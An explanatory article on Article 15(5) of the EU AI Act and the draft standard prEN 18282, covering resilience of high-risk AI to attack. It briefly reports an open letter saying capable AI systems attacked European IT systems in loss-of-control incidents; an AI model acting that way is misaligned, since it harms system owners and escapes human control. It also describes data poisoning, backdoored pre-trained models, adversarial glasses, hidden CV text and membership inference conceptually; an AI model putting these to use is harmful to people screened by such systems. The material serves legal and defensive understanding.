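# Article 15 of the EU AI Act: resilience of high-risk AI systems to attack, and the standards meant to make it checkable

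## Background: high-risk AI, four kinds of attack and the role of standards

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans nine practices, places few requirements on most systems, and applies its strictest product requirements to a class in between, the high-risk AI systems. One of those requirements, Article 15, covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate them or extract secrets from them.

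Article 15(5) lists several kinds of attack but sets no test or required score for any of them. At the European Commission's request, two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards to fill that gap. The most important one for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, a draft on AI-specific cybersecurity. A company that follows such a standard can gain a legal advantage, which raises the question of how secure a system that meets the standard really is.

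### Which systems are high-risk

A system can become high-risk by two routes. The first is through product safety law and requires two conditions, which the European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, and that law must require an outside body to check the product before it goes on sale. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex I* lists laws on medical devices and gas appliances, among others. AI that helps to steer a surgical robot is a typical case.

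An amendment in 2026 narrowed the definition of "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count unless its failure would put someone in danger. Section B of Annex I covers sectors such as civil aviation, where the Act's requirements do not bind products directly and must be introduced through each sector's own laws.

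The second route is a list of uses, mostly of stand-alone software. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* groups them under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. They include programs that filter job applications, grade students, score creditworthiness, rank emergency calls or help judges research the law. The creditworthiness entry excludes systems that detect financial fraud, and the biometrics entry excludes checks that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be.

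A provider can also avoid high-risk classification under Annex III by showing that its system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must document this assessment before it sells the system. Systems that profile people, meaning that they automatically process personal data to evaluate them, cannot use this exemption. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* start from the intended purpose that the provider specifies, so the same model can be high-risk in one product and unregulated in another.

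The *provider* must meet Article 15. The legal definition, which the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, covers any person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, for money or free of charge. A hospital group that commissions a triage program from a software house and runs it under the group's own name is therefore a provider. A company that buys and uses a finished CV-sorting tool is a *deployer*, with different and lighter duties.

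Few providers build every part of their system. They buy data and often start from a model that someone else has trained. The Act requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A provider who downloads a free image-recognition model may therefore be responsible for a component whose maker does not have to give it any information or technical access.

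### Four kinds of attack

Article 15 has a separate paragraph on ordinary errors and faults, such as a dirty lens or a missing value in a form. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, a 2025 paper that compares Article 15 with machine-learning research, treats both robustness and cybersecurity as requirements for resilience against disruptions of performance. The fifth paragraph differs in that it deals with attackers, who can search for an input that makes the system fail even if that input would rarely occur by chance.

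The attacks exploit the way machine learning produces software. A training procedure adjusts a model's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until the model's outputs fit a large set of examples. Programmers do not write the rules by which it recognises a face. The model's behaviour depends on the examples, and nobody can work it out by reading the parameters as they would read a program. The definitions below follow the short ones on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. The illustrations all use the same imaginary system of cameras at a border crossing, which compares travellers' faces with a watch-list, a use that Annex III covers.

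*Data poisoning* means manipulating a model's training data to change its behaviour. Suppose the provider collects training photographs from the web. An attacker posts a few hundred pictures of different people who all wear glasses with the same odd pattern, and labels every picture with one man's name. The model learns to associate the pattern with that man. It performs well in ordinary tests because no test photograph contains the glasses. Once the system is in use, anyone who wears them can pass for him. Researchers call such a hidden trigger a backdoor.

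*Model poisoning*, as the Act uses the term, means manipulating a pre-trained component that the provider uses to build its system. The border system's provider might download a model that already turns a face into a string of numbers, and adapt that model to its own cameras. If an attacker has planted the glasses backdoor in the downloaded model, the backdoor can survive the adaptation. The provider may then check every photograph it collected, find nothing wrong, and still ship a system that contains the backdoor.

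An *adversarial example* is an input designed to make a model err, and using one is called evasion. The attacker doesn't tamper with the training data or the model. For example, a wanted man might use a computer to find the pattern on a pair of glasses that would move the system's numerical description of his face furthest from that of his watch-list picture. He prints the pattern and wears the glasses past the camera. The system finds no match, and a guard notices only that his glasses are loud. Unlike a poisoner, who can teach the model to respond to any pattern he chooses, an evader has to find a pattern to which the model is already vulnerable.

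*Confidentiality attacks* extract or infer things that the system should keep secret, such as its training data or parameters. Models tend to give more confident outputs for examples they were trained on. Someone who is allowed to submit photographs to the border system and read the match scores could therefore estimate whether a particular person's picture was in the training set, which is called membership inference. If the set consisted of asylum seekers' photographs, revealing membership alone would be damaging. With enough queries, an attacker may also be able to train a working copy of the model.

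Ordinary computer security relies heavily on patching and access control, and neither is enough here. A patch corrects a known fault in a program's code. In the border system, the code may be entirely correct and the weakness is in the model's learned parameters, which can't be corrected line by line. The provider can retrain the model on pictures of the glasses used in the attack, but retraining also changes how the model behaves on other inputs, and the attacker can calculate a new pattern against the retrained model.

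Access control keeps unauthorised people away from machines and files, but none of the four attacks requires getting past it. The provider itself fetches the data poisoner's pictures and downloads the poisoned component in the normal way. The man with the printed glasses uses the camera as every other traveller does, and the person who probes for training data may hold a valid account.

The older defences are still necessary. Recital 76, in the Act's explanatory preamble (reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site), describes attacks on training data and trained models alongside attacks on the underlying IT infrastructure. Attackers can easily combine the two. An intruder who breaks into the provider's servers can poison the training set directly, or copy the model's parameters and work out evasion patterns in their own time.

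### How the law and the standards divide the work

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by setting out in law the results they must achieve, called the *essential requirements*, and leaving the technical detail to standards bodies. For example, the law requires that toys for children under three have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. The matching standard makes this checkable with a small cylinder of fixed dimensions. A loose part fails if it fits entirely inside.

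For attacks on AI the steps are these:

1. Article 15(5) lays down the essential requirement, which binds every provider of a high-risk system to which the Act's requirements directly apply.
2. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards, and their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts them.
3. The Commission decides whether to cite a finished standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
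4. From then on, a system that meets the standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*: authorities take it to satisfy those legal requirements that the standard covers.

A *harmonised standard* is one written at the Commission's request for this purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity for general-purpose models, where the Commission relies on a code of practice instead. For high-risk systems, the Act also lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" as a substitute for harmonised standards.

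Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider may protect its system another way, but it must then show with its own arguments and evidence that the result meets Article 15(5). That requirement is so general that most providers will probably prefer to follow the standard. The standard does not change the duty itself, however. Ståhl and Romani (2026) make this point for the European Trade Union Confederation in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, arguing that standards can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create a protection that the legislation does not guarantee.

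Providers use the standard during *conformity assessment*, the check that a high-risk system must pass before it reaches the market. For AI in regulated products, this check follows the procedure in the product's own law, with Article 15 added to the requirements. For the uses in Annex III, providers mostly carry out the check themselves. Outside assessors, which EU law calls notified bodies, currently have a role in Annex III only for biometric systems. The maker of a CV sorter or a credit-scoring program can therefore declare that the program resists attack without an independent expert checking the claim before the product is sold, so the content of the standard matters a great deal.

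The method may not carry over from toys to cyberattacks. One cylinder works for all small parts, but a standard under Article 15(5) has to fit a surgical robot as well as a loan-scoring program, which take different inputs and attract different attackers. Attackers, unlike a child's throat, can also adapt by reading the standard and trying something the test doesn't cover.

### When Article 15 applies

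The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to the uses in Annex III, and a year later to AI in regulated products, but the standards were not ready. The Commission had requested them in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others, including prEN 18282, were still in development.

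The EU therefore postponed the rules. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which is better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. It gives the late standards, together with delays in setting up national authorities, as the reason for the postponement, and it sets these dates for the high-risk requirements, including Article 15:

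| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, such as recruitment or credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 15. It moved machinery out of the directly applicable regime and obliges the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery law. Those requirements are to apply by 2 August 2028.

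The new dates do not depend on the standards. If prEN 18282 is late again, providers of Annex III systems will still have to meet Article 15(5) from December 2027 and work out for themselves what it requires.

A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly. A CV sorter launched in November 2027 and never significantly changed could therefore stay outside Article 15 indefinitely, even as attacks on such systems improve. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, so the border cameras, if a provider put them on the market in 2027, would have to comply by 2 August 2030.

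## What Article 15(5) requires, phrase by phrase

Article 15(5) has three sentences, and the Act defines almost none of the terms in them. The first requires a high-risk system to be resilient against outsiders who try to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The second requires the technical solutions for cybersecurity to suit the circumstances and the risks. The third lists attacks specific to AI and requires the provider to take measures against them "where appropriate".

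Official guidance could settle some of the resulting questions. Article 96 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 96*), and its notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* includes guidelines on the high-risk requirements in its plans for 2026. In May it published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which deals only with whether a system is high-risk. Guidance on compliance is to follow, according to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued any guidelines on Article 15. For now, providers have the wording of the article, the recitals (which guide interpretation but do not bind) and a small amount of commentary.

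### Who counts as an attacker

"Resilient" is weaker than "immune". The measures listed at the end of Article 15(5) include detecting and responding to attacks, which a provider can only do once an attack has begun. One successful attack therefore does not prove a breach of the duty. A system with no successful attacks on record may still fail to comply, since perhaps nobody has tried to attack it. The duty concerns how the provider builds the system, which under Article 15(1) must be designed and developed to reach an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to perform "consistently" in that respect throughout its lifecycle.

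The Act does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle". Henrik Nolte, Miriam Rateike and Michèle Finck discuss both terms in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, the most detailed legal analysis of these paragraphs. They note that researchers often measure consistency by the variance of a score over time. That works better for accuracy than for security, because resistance to attack can collapse in a day when someone publishes a new method, even though the model has not changed. A provider who tests only once, before launch, will have trouble showing consistency in any useful sense.

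The opening sentence covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties". The phrase describes people who break into a system better than it describes most people who attack AI. Suppose a job applicant uploads a CV containing white text on a white background, which a human reader can't see but which raises his score in a CV sorter. The employer invited him to upload the file, so he was authorised if the term refers to access. He was not authorised if it refers to what he did with that access, because the employer allowed him to submit a CV, not to manipulate the ranking.

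The wider reading, on which the applicant counts as unauthorised, has better support. The list in the last sentence includes adversarial examples, which attackers often deliver through the ordinary input channel, as the man with the printed glasses did. If the paragraph excluded anyone with permission to use that channel, its mention of adversarial examples would cover very little. Recital 76, as given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15 Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, has "malicious" where the article has "unauthorised", which puts the emphasis on intent. Recital 77 treats adversarial attacks as one kind of attempt by unauthorised third parties. Nolte, Rateike and Finck also place jailbreaks (inputs that get a language model to drop its safety restrictions) under cybersecurity, and the people who write jailbreaks are often logged in to their own accounts.

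"Third party" is harder to interpret broadly. A bank clerk who learns which entries raise a credit score and uses them to help a friend works for the deployer, the bank. The Act gives deployers duties, such as following the instructions for use, which suggests that a deployer is not a third party. But the clerk acts against the bank's wishes and in that respect resembles an intruder. A provider gains little by leaving this case out, because Article 9, on risk management, requires it to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse anyway, and an outsider who steals the clerk's password can exploit the same weakness.

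A newer question is whether paragraph 5 covers attacks that no person intended. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders whose signatories write that capable AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents in 2026. The company that runs such a system is an unauthorised third party, but it may not have attempted anything. Paragraph 4 of Article 15, on accidental faults, includes faults caused by interaction with "other systems", so a provider could argue that it covers such an attack. Paragraph 5 seems the better fit, because the target needs the same defences whether or not a person intended the attack.

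### Attacks that change nothing

Read alone, the opening sentence covers only attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance, yet the last sentence also lists confidentiality attacks, which may alter none of these. For example, an attacker could work out that a particular asylum seeker's photograph was in the border system's training set without changing how the system works. The mismatch arose during drafting. The opening sentence of the Commission's 2021 proposal already referred to altering a system's use or performance, and the proposal's list of attacks did not include confidentiality attacks. The legislators later added them to the list without mentioning confidentiality in the opening sentence.

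One way to reconcile the two sentences is to count a confidentiality attack only if it helps the attacker alter the system later, as when he copies a model to calculate evasion patterns against it. This reading would protect the provider's parameters but not the asylum seeker. The recital suggests a broader duty, because it covers attempts to "compromise their security properties", which in computer security include confidentiality as well as integrity and availability. It also gives membership inference as an example.

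Nolte, Rateike and Finck likewise read paragraph 5 as protecting all three properties. They also argue that the definition of cybersecurity in the EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 probably applies to Article 15. That definition covers protecting people affected by cyber threats, including those who, like the asylum seeker, never use the system. The last sentence of paragraph 5 is therefore better read as adding to the duty in the first sentence, not just illustrating it.

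### Accident and attack

Besides separating accidents from attacks, paragraphs 4 and 5 differ in the level of protection they require and in the means they mention:

| | Paragraph 4 | Paragraph 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings | Attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit vulnerabilities |
| Level | "As resilient as possible" | Resilient, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |
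| Means | Technical and organisational measures, for instance backup systems | Technical solutions, including measures against the listed attacks |

Nolte, Rateike and Finck argued in February 2025 that the duty against attack is slightly weaker than the duty against accident, citing the different wording of the required levels. In their view, lawmakers asked for an appropriate level of resistance because they could not sensibly demand full resistance from complex models. Nobody can foresee every kind of attack, and no defence is certain to hold even against a known kind, because attackers adapt to it.

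Article 15(1) limits the whole duty to an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity, and Recital 76 repeats the idea. That limit covers the opening sentence of Article 15(5), which has no qualifier of its own, even if "appropriate" later in the paragraph qualifies only the technical solutions.

There are better reasons to doubt that the gap is wide. "As resilient as possible" is less absolute than it sounds because, on the three researchers' own account, the provider may consider the state of the art under paragraph 4, balance robustness against other requirements and leave an acceptable residual risk. The same considerations apply to paragraph 5. Article 9(5) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights through design as far as is technically feasible, and it makes no exception for risks from attackers. When an attack could injure someone, "appropriate"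 and "as possible" therefore require nearly the same thing.

Suppose a fashion brand sells glasses with a pattern that happens to prevent the border cameras' system from finding a match. A traveller who wears them innocently causes an error under paragraph 4, while one who wears them to escape the watch-list commits an attack under paragraph 5. The camera receives the same image from both. Since paragraph 4 already requires the system to be as resilient as possible to the glasses, a weaker duty under paragraph 5 would not reduce what the provider has to do. The difference between the duties can only matter for inputs that would never occur by accident, such as a pattern that someone has calculated against this particular model.

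For those inputs there does seem to be a difference, because an attack, unlike an accident, requires someone with a reason and the means to carry it out. The provider of a program that grades practice essays may reasonably decide that no foreign intelligence service will spend months trying to defeat it, but the provider of the border cameras cannot. The duty in paragraph 5 therefore varies with the threat more than the duty in paragraph 4 does, and it may be no weaker than the paragraph 4 duty when a system has capable attackers and its failure would have serious consequences.

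Comparing single English words can also mislead. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, while Article 55 requires an "adequate" level for the most powerful general-purpose models. In English, "adequate" suggests a minimum, but Nolte, Rateike and Finck found that the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use one word for both. The courts treat all the language versions as equally authentic.

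### How providers work out the appropriate level

The Act provides a method for finding the required level but no figure. Article 8(1) requires providers to meet Article 15 in light of the system's intended purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Article 9 requires them to run a risk management system, which means continuously identifying risks, reducing them and judging the risk that remains.

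The relevant risks are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. If a stolen model would let criminals calculate ways past a border check, the theft creates a risk to other people, and the provider must protect the model's parameters accordingly. The provider's own commercial loss from the theft is not a relevant risk.

"Relevant circumstances" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, which follows ordinary English, a circumstance is relevant if it matters for the purpose at hand. Nolte, Rateike and Finck prefer a broad reading based on Article 13, which requires the instructions for use to include "any known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect cybersecurity. On that reading, Article 15(5) excludes only circumstances that are unknown or unforeseeable, so once researchers have published an attack on a type of model, providers who use that type can no longer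 treat the attack as irrelevant without examining it.

The required level depends on the state of the art, so a provider has to keep up as defences improve and become generally acknowledged. If nobody has a good defence, the provider cannot be at fault for not using one. But Article 9(5) still requires the *residual risk*, meaning the risk that remains after the provider has taken its measures, to be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. A provider that applies every known defence may still have to keep the product off the market because the remaining risk is unacceptable.

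No article defines "acceptable". In most cases the provider decides first, and an authority may later disagree. Article 9(8) requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. A provider therefore may not run the attacks and then set a pass mark just below the results. The Act does not prevent it from choosing a low mark at the outset, though it would have to defend that choice.

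Defending a system against attack can make it worse in other ways. Some studies have found that training a model to resist attack lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs, while others have found the two aims compatible. Article 9(4) allows an "appropriate balance" between requirements, and the technical documentation must record the provider's trade-offs. Nolte, Rateike and Finck do not expect standards to prescribe a ratio, such as 40 to 60. That seems right, because a hospital and a border force might reasonably strike different balances, but it means assessors must judge the provider's reasons as well as its test results.

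Article 15(3) requires providers to declare only accuracy in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to give buyers the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which the provider tested the system and which can be expected, together with the circumstances that may change them. For the border cameras, this could mean warning the border force that certain printed patterns reduce the match rate, without supplying the patterns.

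It is not obvious how to state a "level of cybersecurity". An accuracy of 97 per cent on a described set of faces is meaningful, but a claim that a system resists 97 per cent of attacks means little without an account of what the attackers knew and could do. Article 15(2) is of limited help because it requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not mention cybersecurity by name.

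### Technical solutions and the people who run them

Paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions, whereas paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures". Organisational measures include training staff, assigning responsibility for alarms and deciding who may change a dataset. Other EU laws on security, including the General Data Protection Regulation, explicitly require both kinds, and scholars criticised the omission while the Act was under negotiation.

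Nolte, Rateike and Finck leave open whether Article 15(5) requires organisational measures. They observe that this matters less because deployers must take both technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions. But those measures help only on the deployer's side. A hospital, for example, cannot control who has access to the training data at the company that built its triage program.

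The text gives some reason to think the duty also covers organisational work by the provider. Recital 76 calls for "suitable measures, such as security controls", and does not limit these to technical measures. More importantly, a provider could hardly claim to be able to respond to attacks with tools alone. Software can raise an alarm about a poisoned dataset, but somebody has to investigate the alarm, trace the bad records and decide whether to withdraw the model. The Act's separate requirement for a quality management system would cover much of this work even if Article 15(5) did not.

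### Which vulnerabilities are specific to AI

The last sentence of paragraph 5 applies to "AI specific vulnerabilities". Nolte, Rateike and Finck propose a replacement test for identifying them. Under this test, a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear when the AI was replaced with something that does the same job without AI.

Only some of the border system's vulnerabilities are specific to AI. An intruder who guesses an administrator's password could delete a name from the watch-list even if human guards compared the faces, so that vulnerability is not specific to AI. The wanted man could also wear glasses with a pattern calculated to make the model err. This vulnerability is specific to AI because the pattern would have no particular effect on a guard.

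The test is less decisive when the result depends on what replaces the model. White text in a CV can fool a learned model or a program that counts keywords, but not a recruiter reading a printout. The vulnerability therefore counts as specific to AI if the model is compared with the recruiter, but not if it is compared with the keyword program. The comparison with conventional software seems more useful, since the phrase is presumably meant to identify vulnerabilities that ordinary software security would miss.

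The borderline cases matter little, because a weakness that fails the replacement test still falls within the general duty. The opening sentence covers "system vulnerabilities" of every kind, and according to Recital 76, providers must take the underlying computer infrastructure into account as appropriate. For such a weakness, the provider loses only the guidance in the list of attacks and measures.

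### "Where appropriate" and the five verbs

The provider's solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" AI-specific attacks. This list is broader than the European Commission's non-binding summary of the article, which mentions only measures to prevent attacks. It is also broader than the 2021 proposal, which had only "prevent" and "control for".

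The Act does not define the verbs, though the draft standard does. In their ordinary senses, they follow an attack from beginning to end. If someone tries to poison the border system's training photographs, the provider might:

- prevent the attack by accepting photographs only from sources it has checked;
- detect it by looking for labels that do not fit the faces;
- respond by suspending the affected model and sending travellers to a guard;
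- resolve it by removing the bad photographs and retraining.

"Control for" is the least clear of the five. It probably means limiting the damage from attacks that the other measures miss, for example by never using a match alone to decide whether someone may enter.

The "and" in "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" suggests that a provider should consider all five kinds of measure, but they are not equally useful against every attack. Prevention matters most for confidentiality attacks, because once somebody has extracted a medical record from a model, retraining the model cannot undo the disclosure. After an evasion attack on a CV sorter, by contrast, the employer still has the manipulated file and can rank the candidates again.

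"Where appropriate" allows a provider to omit measures that would serve no purpose. For example, a company that trains a model from scratch, using no pre-trained components, does not need a procedure for vetting them. Nolte, Rateike and Finck take the list to mean that the provider must still at least assess whether measures for the training data, the pre-trained components, the model and its inputs are appropriate. A provider that omits a measure should therefore be able to explain why, and failing to consider an attack that the Act lists would be a poor defence.

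### What a model flaw is

The list ends with "model flaws", the only item that is not an attack. The term has no established meaning in machine-learning research. In ordinary software, a flaw is usually a bug caused by a programmer's mistake. If the Act meant only bugs, the item would add little to what conventional security already requires. It would also not fit the rest of the list, since evasion and membership inference exploit models that work exactly as built.

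Nolte, Rateike and Finck therefore propose that a model flaw is any flaw that lets someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. Suppose a credit-scoring model has learned from past loans that applicants who mention a certain employer nearly always repay. Nobody planted the pattern and the code contains no error, but any applicant who discovers it can raise their score by entering that employer's name. Under the proposed definition, this is a model flaw that the provider must deal with, even though it would not count if "flaw" meant only a bug.

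Their definition makes better sense of the text, although it is close to circular, since a vulnerability is already a weakness that someone can exploit. In practice, it makes "model flaws" a catch-all for weaknesses that the named attacks do not describe. This does not enlarge the duty greatly, because the list is not exhaustive anyway, but a provider will find it harder to argue that a weakness falls outside paragraph 5 because the Act does not name the relevant attack. The three researchers want standards and guidelines to define "model flaws".

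### The model or the whole system

Article 15 applies to *systems*, whereas researchers usually attack and defend models. A system also includes sensors, databases, user interfaces and the software that handles a model's inputs and outputs. *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act* (2023), a report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the Act as then proposed, interprets the requirement as applying to the whole system and not directly to its components. A system with a vulnerable model can therefore comply if other measures reduce the risk enough. At the border, a guard could look at every traveller whose glasses cover much of the face, and the provider could limit how many photographs one account may submit.

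Nolte, Rateike and Finck agree that the system has to comply but give its components more weight. On their reading, the provider must assess each component separately, including each model, and derive the result for the system from those assessments. The two positions differ mainly in the evidence they would require. Under the Joint Research Centre's approach, a provider starts with a security risk assessment of the system's design and can concentrate on whatever protects the people affected. Nolte, Rateike and Finck would also require findings about the model, however good the protection around it is.

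There is a good case for requiring both. A provider who relies on a guard to catch the model's errors can tell whether one guard is enough only if it knows how often an attacker can cause those errors. But good results for each component do not guarantee that the whole system is secure. Attackers look for the weakest point, and a measure that helps in one place can do harm in another. For example, displaying a detailed match score helps the guard notice doubtful matches, but it also gives anyone probing for training data the information that membership inference depends on. Nolte, Rateike and Finck recognise the problem and suggest that evaluators formally describe how they assess a whole system, including how its technical solutions depend on one another.

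The Joint Research Centre warned that protection outside the model may not always make up for the model's weaknesses, and that compliance with the cybersecurity requirement may not be feasible for some high-risk systems using emerging AI technologies. This probably affects systems most when their outputs take effect immediately, with no person or second mechanism in between.

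## How the standards are requested, written and cited

Article 15(5) leaves many questions open, such as what "model flaws" means and which attacks a provider should test, and the standard's writers will have to settle many of them. They follow the procedure in Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation. After the Commission requests a standard and before it decides whether to cite it, the national standards bodies comment and vote on each draft. By early December 2026, prEN 18282 had gone out for national comments, but CEN and CENELEC had not yet published it as a standard.

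### The Commission's request

The Commission requested the AI standards on 22 May 2023, in a decision numbered C(2023)3215, which standards bodies call M/593. The Act entered into force 14 months later, so the drafters started work on standards for a law that was still under negotiation. An early version of the request, the European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (2022), listed ten subjects for standards, including cybersecurity, and set a deadline of 31 January 2025 for all ten.

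That draft described the cybersecurity standard in the bill's wording at the time. It called for "organisational and technical solutions" to prevent and control attacks on training data, trained models and the underlying IT infrastructure. It did not mention poisoned pre-trained components or confidentiality attacks by name. The Commission expected the law to change and noted in the draft that it might have to amend the request once the Act was final.

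The European Commission adopted a new request on 23 June 2025, in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). CEN and CENELEC list the decision as M/613 and call it an amendment of the first request, M/593, although legally it repeals and replaces that request. The ten subjects stay the same. CEN and CENELEC had reported significant delays in September 2024, and the new request gave them until 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the Commission adopted it.

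### What the request requires on attacks and testing

The passage on cybersecurity is now three sentences long. It requires the standards to "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(5) and to take due account of the essential requirements in the Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of products with digital elements. The standards must therefore cover the paragraph's list of attacks and its five verbs, from "prevent" to "control for", and the drafters must resolve its ambiguities. For example, the Commission did not explain what a model flaw is, so the drafters have to decide, but a standard may not define a term in a way that contradicts the aims of the Act.

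The new request no longer mentions organisational solutions, because Article 15(5) mentions only technical ones. The scope of prEN 18282 still covers "organizational and technical solutions", much as the 2022 draft request did.

For all ten subjects, the request says that a standard must include, "where applicable", testing procedures, "objectively verifiable criteria" and workable methods for assessing compliance. A criterion is objectively verifiable, in the ordinary sense of the words, if two competent assessors with the same evidence would reach the same result. The cylinder for small toy parts meets that definition, but an instruction to "use suitable defences" does not, because the assessors could disagree about what is suitable.

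However, a criterion can be verifiable and still require very little. Suppose a standard required the provider of the border cameras to record every defence it considered against patterned glasses, with its reasons for rejecting each one. Assessors could agree on whether the record exists, but the cameras might still miss everyone who wears the glasses. The request allows such criteria because it accepts specifications based on a process or a methodology as well as a technology. A standard could therefore specify how providers should choose a threshold without setting one.

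The request is more demanding on accuracy than on cybersecurity. The standards must require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics and levels. Where justified, they must also set out metrics for particular kinds of system, to be measured against "suitably defined levels". The cybersecurity passage has no equivalent, so drafters could leave out every pass mark for attacks without obviously breaching the request. The Commission had some reason to treat the two subjects differently, since a score for resistance to attack means little without a description of the attacker.

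The standards must take into account the "state of the art", and the definition of that term limits them further. The request defines it as consolidated knowledge that people in the field accept as good practice, which does not necessarily include research still at the experimental stage. This protects providers from having to adopt a defence that has only been shown to work in a laboratory. But attackers can use new techniques before knowledge about them is consolidated, so the standards will usually lag behind attacks.

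The same standard has to serve very different products. The Commission concedes in the request that drafters cannot always consider each intended purpose. At a minimum, they must offer a range of technical solutions from which a provider can choose. They may also write specifications for one sector, or for biometric systems such as the border cameras. The Commission sets specific requirements for such tailored rules only for human oversight and accuracy, and leaves the choice to the drafters for cybersecurity.

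Every harmonised standard must contain a table that links its clauses to the legal requirements they are meant to cover. In prEN 18282 this table is Annex ZA. If a standard covers a requirement only partly, the table must identify what is missing. A clause that merely refers to another standard may not be presented as covering the requirement that the other standard addresses. These rules matter because the presumption of conformity extends only to requirements that the cited standard covers.

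### Which draft covers which part of Article 15

The request treats accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects, and JTC 21 has divided Article 15 accordingly. It first planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one part of the prEN 18229 series, "AI trustworthiness framework", but in 2026 it reorganised the series and gave each its own part. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes part 4 as covering terminology, requirements and guidance for accuracy in any sector. The project page *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, lists part 5, on robustness.

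| Subject | Provision of the Act | Standard or draft |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Article 15(3) | prEN 18229-4 |
| Robustness against errors and faults | Article 15(4) | EN 18229-5 (planned number) |
| Resilience against attacks | Article 15(5) | prEN 18282 |
| Risk management | Article 9 | prEN 18228 |
| Quality management | Article 17 | EN 18286 (published) |

According to DIN, the project on robustness began on 4 August 2026, almost three months after the draft on attacks, prEN 18282, went out for comment. The drafters can presumably reuse text from the earlier joint part, but their standard will probably still appear later. Providers may therefore have a standard for deliberate attacks before they have the one on accidental faults.

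Working Group 5 of JTC 21 is writing the cybersecurity standard, and Working Group 4 is writing the robustness standard. This split could cause problems when an accident and an attack give the system the same input. For example, one traveller might wear fashionable glasses that happen to defeat the border cameras, and an attacker might wear the same glasses on purpose. If one standard required a test with such glasses and the other did not, the provider would have to guess which applied. The Commission foresaw this kind of problem and requires CEN and CENELEC to treat accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity coherently, so that the standards together support the general duty in Article 15(1).

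prEN 18282 also depends on its companions. Its introduction, in the free sample of CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*, explains that the draft does not set up a risk management system of its own. It gives providers methods for finding the weaknesses, threats and risks that are specific to AI, and they then consider these within their overall risk management, the subject of prEN 18228. EN 18286 deals with the provider's organisation, including its procedures and responsibilities. A provider that worked through prEN 18282 alone would therefore have a list of risks from attacks, without the full process for weighing them against the system's other risks.

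prEN 18282 does not cover conventional IT security, which it leaves to existing standards and practices, even though the first sentence of Article 15(5) covers system vulnerabilities of every kind. The Commission's rules require Annex ZA to show such gaps, because otherwise a provider could assume the standard covers a stolen administrator's password as well as a poisoned dataset.

### Drafting and public enquiry

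CEN and CENELEC set up the committee JTC 21 in 2021. Its members come from industry, small companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. The committee may build on international standards, but only if they are compatible with the Act's aims and definitions. It must take account of work by ETSI, the European standards body for telecommunications, which has expertise in security.

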